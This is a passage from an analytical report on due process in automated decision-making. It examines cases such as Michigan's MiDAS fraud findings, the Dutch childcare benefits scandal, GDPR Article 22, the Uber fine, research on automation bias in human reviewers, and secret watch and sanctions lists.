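Other reversals depended on who had the burden of proof. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. On review, it dropped such a case unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of those people may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency now had to prove it and often couldn't.

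The state also had money at stake. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund receiving penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that lawmakers had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### Cahoo and Bauserman

Cahoo, Mendyk, Cole and two others sued agency officials and contractors in federal court. In 2019 the appeals court let their due process claim go ahead. Assuming their allegations were true, it held that any reasonable official would have known that people were entitled to notice and a hearing before the state took their property, even when a computer made the decision.

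Four years later, after the parties had gathered evidence, the same court ruled for the two supervisors still in the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* explains that the state had not cut off benefits that any of the four remaining plaintiffs were still receiving. It had sent each of them notices and had taken money only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful, so the supervisors were immune from damages. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, and claims against two contractors were still pending.

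The distinction makes sense as a rule about what officials should have known, but it is weaker as an account of how people are protected. A year's delay helps only people who know it has started, and these plaintiffs said they had learned of the findings from a credit report, a bill or a missing tax refund.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before resolving his protest. In September it declared its own findings "null and void". He had been eligible all along. The agency returned the money, but the court held that people in his position could also sue the state for damages, because no other remedy was adequate.

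The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), roughly 6 percent of those accused. A six-month deadline for notifying the state of a claim probably kept out many others, as it had already excluded one of the original plaintiffs. The agency had separately said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

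### Full repayment for a small fault

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents lost money before their cases were reviewed, and the size of the demands made this much more damaging. Parents received an allowance in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not document their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 but could prove paying only €800 of a €1,000 contribution might have to repay all €10,000.

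The tax authority used a risk model to select applications for checking, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that its use of nationality was discriminatory. But many cases began with officials investigating childminding agencies, so the affair was not due to the model alone. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose allowance the tax authority had stopped on suspicion of fraud before properly examining each family's case. Parents then waited a long time for a decision on their objections while their debts built up.

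A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials, lawmakers and judges had all failed these parents. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. The highest administrative court had accepted demands for full repayment until October 2019. An earlier hearing could have helped a parent who had the missing receipt. It would have done little for a parent who really was €200 short, because the hearing officer would have applied the same rule.

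### What the agency could have checked first

The UK tax authority, HMRC, already had information that could have prevented many of its mistakes. It pays child benefit, which people can lose if they move abroad. In August 2025 it began comparing its records with Home Office air travel data to find parents who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) counts 23,794 enquiries in this first rollout.

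The travel data included flights that people had booked but never taken. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes Sharna Vincent, whose family cancelled a trip to Portugal because of illness in 2023 and received a letter about it two years later. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 13,700 families wrongly lost their payments for a time. That is about 58 percent of the number of enquiries.

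When HMRC tested the scheme in 2024, it also checked payroll tax records early in the process, because someone with regular wages from a British employer probably still lives in Britain. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* found that HMRC removed this check for the rollout, and that many more eligible families lost their payments as a result. After the complaints, HMRC said it would contact parents before stopping payments and give them a month to reply.

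Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, also ended people's coverage before finishing its own checks. Medicaid has many eligibility categories, and someone who no longer qualifies as the parent of a young child may still qualify because of a disability. In August 2024 a federal judge held that TennCare had ended coverage without considering other categories, that its notices were missing or misleading, and that it had denied people the chance to contest its decisions (Network for Public Health Law). The judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are owed. The *AMC Case Explainer* (National Health Law Program, 2024) attributes the faults partly to the state's eligibility software.

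According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024), the plaintiffs wanted the state to restore coverage to everyone in the group who had lost it, and to end it again only after a reliable review had shown that the person no longer qualified.

### When does a prior hearing pay for itself?

The *Mathews* test weighs the person's loss, the risk of error and the cost of more procedure, which invites a calculation. Suppose a wrong cut costs a person $2,000, and a hearing beforehand costs $150 and corrects every error. The hearing is worth holding when:

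share of cuts that are wrong × $2,000 > $150

Hearings break even at an error rate of 7.5 percent, or 15 percent if they catch only half the errors. The break-even rate falls as the loss grows. Cahoo's $28,380 penalty would have justified a $150 hearing even if only one such penalty in 189 was wrong.

A fairer calculation would also include the benefits the agency pays while it waits for the hearing. Suppose the benefit is $100 a week, the hearing takes four weeks, and the agency never recovers what it pays to ineligible people in that time. Each justified cut then costs the agency an extra $400, and the break-even point rises to about 23 percent. If the hearing takes one week, the break-even point is about 12 percent. An agency worried about the cost of prior hearings would therefore save more by holding them sooner than by making each one slightly cheaper.

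Offering a hearing only to people who ask for one, as in *Goldberg*, can be worthwhile even when the error rate is below the 7.5 percent threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cuts are wrong. If 40 of the 50 people affected ask for a hearing, along with 60 people whose cuts were correct, the agency spends $15,000 on 100 hearings and prevents $80,000 in losses. This works only if the notice reaches people and tells them enough to know whether the agency is wrong, and in Michigan it often did neither.

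### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows a new system's error rate when it starts. Michigan published its 93 percent figure more than three years after launching MiDAS. A judge applying *Mathews* on the first day would have had to rely on the agency's expectations. Ho and colleagues argue that the test therefore implies a duty to evaluate, because an agency cannot say whether staff or software poses the greater risk of a wrongful cut until it measures both.

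An average error rate can also hide a group with a much higher error rate. Suppose 5 percent of cuts are wrong, but all the mistakes fall on people with irregular earnings, who make up a tenth of those cut. Half the cuts in that group are wrong, so a $150 hearing for someone in the group prevents an average loss of $1,000. The calculation also leaves out Citron's point that finding one fault in a program can help everyone the fault affects.

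The state returned Bauserman's money, but a refund does not restore a tenancy or remove a bankruptcy from someone's record. Suppose one wrong cut in ten leads to an eviction that costs the family another $10,000. The average loss rises to $3,000 and the break-even point falls to 5 percent. Even this assumes that $10,000 correctly values the harm of a child changing schools and a family sleeping in a car, and *Mathews* gives judges no method for setting that figure.

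### The case for acting first

Agencies have good reasons to act quickly. Ho and colleagues cite an official estimate that 11 percent of American unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, or about $100 billion, went to fraud. An identity thief who has been paid will not come to a hearing or return the money. Prior hearings also take staff away from new claims. During the pandemic, some agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims, and for much of 2020 more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their first payment. Delay can harm an eligible applicant as much as a wrongful cut harms a current recipient.

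Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and later paid billions to real fraudsters, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

But the argument from urgency applies to money that is about to be paid out. Much of MiDAS's work concerned benefits that people had already received, sometimes years before, so waiting another two months to hear from them would have cost the state very little. Yet the legal case for a prior hearing is weaker here, since *Goldberg* most clearly protects people who are still receiving payments, and the appeals court found the law less clear about collecting old debts.

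### Ways to wait without paying for ever

An agency can measure a system's errors before letting it cut anyone off. It could run the software without acting on its flags, then fully investigate a random sample of 200 flagged cases. At $150 each, that would cost $30,000. If 30 of the 200 flags proved wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 10 and 20 percent, which is above the simple break-even point. The agency would need to test again if it changed a safeguard after the test. HMRC's pilot could not show how its rollout would perform, because HMRC had removed the payroll check in between.

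Another option is to keep paying until the person has had a chance to answer. For HMRC this would have been cheap. Child benefit in 2025 was £26.05 a week for a first child and £17.25 for each further one. Even if all 23,794 families had two children and none was eligible, four more weeks of payments would have cost about £4.1 million, compared with the £366 million HMRC expects the scheme to save over five years. Claimants who lose may have to repay more, so the agency should let them decline continued payment.

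For suspected identity theft, a short hold is easier to justify. The agency could delay a payment for ten days, tell the person exactly what it doubts, and accept proof of identity by phone or at an office. Who bears the burden of proof depends on what happens after the ten days. Under MiDAS, failing to respond led to a finding of fraud, even when the agency had written to the wrong address. Ending the hold automatically unless the agency has found real evidence would put the burden on the agency, which would pay the person but could keep investigating.

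## Does a human reviewer restore the protection?

Companies and agencies often defend their software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Much of the law accepts this defence, and some laws require a human decision. How well the person's involvement protects those affected depends on whether that person can recognise a wrong result and change it.

### Why the law looks for a person

American administrative law has long expected an official to think about each case. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders complained that the agriculture secretary had set their fees without considering the evidence. The Supreme Court said that assistants could sift the evidence, but that the official responsible had to weigh it: "The one who decides must hear." In 1941, when the dispute returned, the Court said that the traders' lawyers should not have questioned the secretary about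 how he reached his decision, so people could rarely check whether an official had considered the evidence.

The lack of a human decision can also hurt the person the law is meant to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter recorded no decision and so did not bind the office, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

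### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Europe's main rule on human involvement is Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit or an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

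An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

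Data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects. They also say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so a bank can't avoid the rule by paying someone to approve every score.

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) concerned a different way around the rule. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the bureau could say it hadn't refused the loan.

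Under the judgment, the test is what determined the refusal, regardless of who signed it. But the judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". If a bank rejects 98 percent of applicants below a certain score, the score is probably decisive. At 60 percent it is harder to say, and a court would need to know what else the loan officers considered.

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked their driving and customer ratings. It automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed some accounts whose ratings stayed low. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the regulator's statement that "There was no human assessment here." The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough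 about the automated decisions.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the suspensions had a significant effect because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber.

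Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The regulator says Uber has stopped the violations. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates the fine at about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 percent, and notes that the regulator did not divide it between the two violations.

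If the regulator's account is correct, this was an easy case, because nobody reviewed the decisions. An earlier lawsuit by other drivers raised the harder question of how much review is enough. Uber told an Amsterdam court that specialists investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court accepted this in 2021 because the drivers had not disputed it, as EU Law Analysis (2021) explains.

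An appeal court largely reversed that result in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Requiring the company to show this seems the better approach, since only the company has records of what its reviewers did, and a driver can't disprove its claim that they investigated.

### Britain moves the human to the end

Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies and agencies may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, although tight limits remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The Act treats a decision as automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", so it still covers decisions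 that a person approves without really reviewing them.

This makes the human reviewer part of an appeal, and few people appeal. If a lender refuses 10,000 people and they ask for a review as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, a person will review only 1,150 of the refusals. People also have to know that they can ask, and in a Dutch regulator's survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

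The European Commission proposed a change in the same direction in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an organisation may decide by machine alone even when a human could have made the same decision. Supporters of the package want simpler rules and lower compliance costs. EDRi, a digital rights group, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal abandons the prohibition.

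The EU's member states may not accept the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents their governments, appeared to drop them. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks on the final law can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a new law.

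### Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias by asking people to make a decision about teachers' jobs. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

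| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The second pattern is selective adherence, in which a reviewer may correct a harsh prediction about one person but accept the same prediction about someone from an ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal. These results are weaker evidence against automation bias than they first appear, because they show only that people trusted an algorithm no more than an expert, and people can trust both too much.

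Lending and hiring professionals also did badly at spotting an unfair system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre found that 1,400 such professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. This is not very surprising, because bias is a pattern across many cases and a reviewer sees one file at a time. A loan officer who reads a plausible refusal of one woman can't tell that the system would have approved a man with the same finances.

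Training did not remove the problem in a trial with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed the cases with advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and covered only medical diagnosis. A newer model would not necessarily have changed the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more convincing.

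Reviewers can also become less attentive when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found this in an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. An official who has approved 300 correct refusals in a row is in a similar position when the next one is wrong.

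Human review also gets worse when corrections take more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many agencies similarly let officials agree with one click but require them to write a justification if they disagree.

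### Reviewers at work

The American insurer Cigna had doctors sign refusals that a program had prepared. The program picked out claims for tests and treatments that weren't on Cigna's list of acceptable ones for the patient's diagnosis. *ProPublica* reported in 2023 that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, since patients had already had the treatment, but those patients could still be billed for it.

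Staff at Polish job centres had more authority but hardly used it. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. It reported that clerks lacked time and worried about how their supervisors would react. The computer may also have usually been right, so the low figure does not prove that the clerks were failing. Poland ended the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

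Nurses in Arkansas could not change the algorithm's result. In Michigan, staff took part in many of the fraud findings, but the unemployment agency later reversed 44 percent of those it reviewed.

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores calls about possible child neglect and staff decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the program alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated. The workers' decisions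 reduced it to 9 points.

Unlike Cigna's doctors, these workers had information the program had not used. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can at best repeat the calculation.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that due process includes judgment by a human, and that governments should not be able to contract it away. On this view, a person facing a serious loss is owed the attention of someone who can understand their account and answer for the result. The argument is strong when a rule requires judgment about, for example, whether a parent had a good reason for missing a deadline, and it doesn't depend on humans being more accurate. But it cannot justify Cigna's procedure, because a doctor who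 spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has not judged it.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can use machine learning within existing American law, including due process, if they design and oversee it properly. Coglianese adds that well-run systems may make fewer errors than officials, who get tired and treat similar cases differently. The asylum figures support his point about consistency. Requiring a human can even make a good system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

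His argument depends on the system being well run and better than the officials it replaces, and an agency has to establish both each time. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this for bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025). A risk score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate.

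Aziz Huq draws a different conclusion from similar doubts about human judgment. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he rejects such a right in favour of a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". That would put the effort into testing the system, but it would do little for someone whose circumstances the designers never thought of.

Daniel Ho and his co-authors hold that safeguards should vary with the degree of automation. A program that only sorts the post for a caseworker would need fewer safeguards than one that stops payments. But the official description of how automated a process is may be wrong, so it would be better to judge by what happens in practice. If clerks follow the computer in more than 99 percent of cases, as in Poland, the agency should have to meet the standards for full automation unless it can show that the clerks check the computer's results properly.

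In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He concludes that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Oversight also lets an agency blame the official who approved a bad result, even when the fault lies with whoever chose the software. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the proposal.

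Green is right that the agency should have to supply the evidence. The Allegheny results suggest that some agencies could, so his findings are a better argument for testing reviewers than for giving up on them.

### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch regulator has begun to define what counts as real review. Its draft guidance said reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the draft itself, suggests that meaningful intervention is generally easier to arrange for rule-based software than for machine learning, where it may be unclear how the inputs produced the result. Fixed rules generally do make a result easier to understand, but Arkansas used them and still left its nurses powerless to overrule it. The final guidelines say intervention must not be merely symbolic,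 according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

An agency could turn these principles into measurements:

| Need | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent with the file open, compared with the time a careful reading takes | Staff approve cases in batches |
| Information | Share of reviews in which staff opened documents the system had not used | The screen shows only a score and a summary |
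| Authority | Share of attempted changes that take effect, and the extra work each one requires | Only disagreement needs a supervisor's approval |
| Independence | How often staff change their own first answer after seeing the machine's | Staff who disagree get worse appraisals |

Time is the easiest to budget for. An agency that refuses 100,000 claims a year and allows ten minutes for each needs about 16,700 hours of review, or roughly ten full-time staff. At Cigna's pace, the review would take 33 hours. If the agency has budgeted for one reviewer, we can tell without an experiment that most files will go unread. The same arithmetic applies to officers who approve military targets.

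The agency can measure independence by asking staff to record a provisional decision before they see the machine's. This may also improve their work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such steps made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice than showing them an explanation did. But people disliked the steps that helped most, so a busy office may be tempted to drop them.

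The override rate, or how often reviewers change the result, is the figure an agency is most likely to have, but it can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 refusals, 100 of which are wrong, and each overturns 60, an override rate of 6%. The first reviewer overturns 50 wrong refusals and 10 correct ones. The second picks cases at random, so only about six of the 60 are likely to have been wrong.

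An agency could tell these two apart by planting known errors, as it could to test an AI that reviews appeals. It would mix the planted files into an ordinary day's work and keep them from affecting any real claimant. If a team caught 30 of 50, its true success rate would probably lie between about 46 and 74 percent. The agency should also count the correct decisions that the team wrongly changed, since a reviewer who overturns every decision would catch every error.

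## What remains of these safeguards when a system selects targets?

A benefits agency that makes a mistake can usually tell the person, listen to them and pay them back. Governments find this much harder when they use lists or software to choose targets for a travel ban, an asset freeze, removal from the country or an armed attack. A letter sent before an asset freeze gives the target time to move the money. The file may contain an informer's report or an intercepted call, and showing it could expose the source. Publishing the criteria for comment could show people how to avoid matching them. An appeal cannot help someone who has already been killed in an attack.

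Some of these harms can be undone, though. A bank can release frozen money, and an airline can let someone board a later flight. Courts have added safeguards to some secret lists, and most of those safeguards apply after the government has acted.

### Yassin Kadi's frozen money

On 17 October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze the money of people on the list. The European Union added Kadi to its own list two days later, and nobody showed him the evidence for either listing.

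The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008. The Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's* (2008) explains that the EU did not have to give Kadi reasons or a hearing beforehand, because a freeze works only if it comes as a surprise. But it had to give him the reasons when it imposed the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards, and he had waited almost seven years. The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure before he could move the money.

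The EU sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of reasons that October and gave him 19 days to respond. He replied that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him, and he asked for the evidence. The EU listed him again on 28 November. According to the court's second judgment (available on the legal database BAILII), the European Commission had no evidence beyond the summary. One allegation was that planning sessions for an attack "may have taken place" at a bank in which Kadi held shares. Kadi now had reasons and a chance to answer them, but the officials reading his answer had no way to check whether it or the allegations were correct.

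A lower EU court annulled Kadi's second listing in September 2010, and the highest court dismissed the appeals in July 2013. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013), most of the reasons for listing him were specific enough for him to contest, but the authorities had produced nothing to support them. The authorities bore the burden of proof, whereas Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system put it on the people accused.

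The judgment also tells courts how to handle secret evidence. The authorities cannot withhold it from the judges by citing secrecy. If the judges find no good reason to keep it from the listed person and the authorities still won't disclose it, the judges must ignore it. If there is a good reason, the person may get only a summary, and the judges must consider whether to give the evidence less weight because the person couldn't answer it.

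This compromise is workable but leaves a gap. Suppose an informer says that a man met a bomber in Sarajevo on 3 May. A judge might find the report convincing, while the man could disprove it with a passport stamp if he knew the date.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after he applied to an Ombudsperson. The Security Council created the office in December 2009 to examine removal requests from people on the al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the applicant and reports to the sanctions committee.

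Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, reported in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil* (2025) that 105 requests had completed the process by March 2025. The committee refused 33 and granted 72, which took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list.

As with other appeals, this 69 percent success rate doesn't measure how often listings are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also considers whether a listing is justified now, so someone who has left al-Qaida can succeed even if the original listing was right. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, Malanjum (2024) suggests that few people apply partly because many don't know the process exists.

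Applicants used to receive a summary of the Ombudsperson's report. Since June 2024 they have been entitled to the whole report except security-sensitive passages. But the process is slow and easy to obstruct. Yassine Chekkouri came off the list in August 2024, 14 months after the Ombudsperson passed his case to the committee. Seven states did not reply to requests for information in the two cases that finished in that six-month period. A committee member can also refer a removal recommendation to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

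A safeguard that relies on one official is fragile if that official lacks the money to do the job. The office depends on the UN for money and staff, and Malanjum had to postpone one interview with an applicant because there was no travel budget. In March 2025, after complaining that the office lacked full autonomy, he gave notice that he would resign that October.

### The No Fly List

The US No Fly List bars people from commercial flights to, from or within the United States, or through its airspace. Until 2015, travellers turned away by an airline could complain to the government, but it would not tell them whether they were on the list.

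A group of them sued, and a federal judge applied the *Mathews* test. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014) describes people who had lost jobs, missed medical care and spent long periods away from their spouses and children. The judge also gave great weight to national security, but the risk of error counted against the government. Officials needed only a "reasonable suspicion" to list someone, and the record contained only their side. A court reviewing the decision would read the same record.

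The ruling cites the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, whom the government listed in 2004 because of human error. The government soon took her off the No Fly List but did not discover the mistake until 2013, and she continued to have trouble travelling. A judge eventually ordered the government to remove references to the error from all its databases. The American government also shared watch-list information with 22 other governments, so correcting one list would not necessarily have corrected the copies.

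The travellers asked for notice only after an airline had refused to let them board, which weakened the government's argument that notice would warn terrorists. The judge held the complaints procedure unconstitutional, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 2015 the government announced that it would tell US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list and might give reasons. The travellers still received no meaningful evidence or hearing, according to their lawyers' account, the ACLU's *Kashem et al v. Barr et al*. An appeals court ruled for the government in October 2019 (Fisher 2019, in *Kashem v. Barr*).

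The court also rejected an argument that the listing criteria were too vague because they required officials to predict crimes. Justia's *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) explains that the criteria were reasonably clear when applied to what these travellers had allegedly done. A prediction is still very hard to rebut, because someone can prove that they weren't at a past meeting but not that they won't attack a plane in the future.

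The government could also avoid a ruling by taking someone off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said FBI agents had offered to remove him if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him without explanation. It then asked the courts to dismiss the case, promising not to list him again based on the information it had. The Supreme Court unanimously refused in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), because the promise did not rule out listing him again for doing the same things. The Court did not decide whether Fikre should have been on the list, but its decision lets a lawsuit continue after the kind of concession that Australia used to keep Robodebt from reaching higher tribunals.

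### Two journalists and a kill list

The US government has also kept lists of people it may kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, two journalists asked a federal court in Washington to have their names removed. Ahmad Zaidan, of Al Jazeera, relied on a leaked intelligence presentation that *The Intercept* had published in 2015. It showed that SKYNET, a program that analysed phone and travel data to find al-Qaida couriers, had flagged him. A journalist who travels to interview militants can easily produce the same phone and travel patterns as a courier.

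In June 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims because the flag did not show that he was on a kill list. But she let Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporting from Syria, pursue his due process claim. He said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in 2016. She held that a court could consider whether the government had to give a citizen a chance to be heard before deciding to kill him.

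The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. Whether it had targeted Kareem was itself a secret, and Collyer dismissed the case in 2019 because it could not continue without that information. An appeals court ended the case in 2021 on a different ground, holding that Kareem had not plausibly alleged that the United States had carried out the strikes and aimed them at him. He could hardly have made a stronger case without the government's records. The European judges in Kadi's case could ignore an accusation that the authorities wouldn't support with evidence, but that approach works only when the government admits that it has listed the person.

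### 1.3 million students in one check

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) acted against foreign students in spring 2025, the problem was that hardly anyone looked at the individual cases, not that the evidence was secret. Officials had run about 1.3 million names through the FBI's National Crime Information Center and found about 6,400 matches, according to accounts by *Politico* and the Associated Press of a court hearing that April. ICE then terminated thousands of records in the database that tracks whether foreign students are complying with their visas.

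A match did not mean that a student had committed a crime. Prosecutors had dropped a reckless driving charge against Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, but his name was on a spreadsheet of 734 students. Within a day, an official replied with an instruction to terminate them all. Even one person working the full 24 hours would have had less than two minutes for each student.

Bulk checks also turn a small error rate into many mistakes. If a search wrongly matched one name in 1,000, a list of 1.3 million would produce 1,300 false matches, about a fifth of the number ICE found.

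Many students learned of the change from their universities. They feared arrest, and some stopped working or attending classes. The government later argued that ending a record did not in itself end a student's legal status. *Politico* counted more than 100 lawsuits, with temporary orders against the government in more than 50 of them. On 25 April the government said it would restore the records, including those of students who had not sued, while it wrote a new policy. In May a federal judge in California temporarily barred ICE from arresting the affected students anywhere in the country on the basis of their terminated status.

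The students' case shows that an ordinary safeguard like advance notice can work in immigration enforcement. ICE already knew their addresses and universities, and a week's notice would have let Patel send proof that prosecutors had dropped the charge. The government had little reason to fear that people enrolled on degree courses would disappear because of an old traffic case.

By 2026 ICE was also using software to choose where to look for people. *404 Media* reported in January that ELITE, a tool built by the data company Palantir, put possible deportation targets on a map and gave each address a confidence score. Such a score estimates whether someone lives at an address, not whether the government may deport them. If an officer also treats a score of 95 as evidence that the person can be deported, the officer has made that legal decision, not the software.

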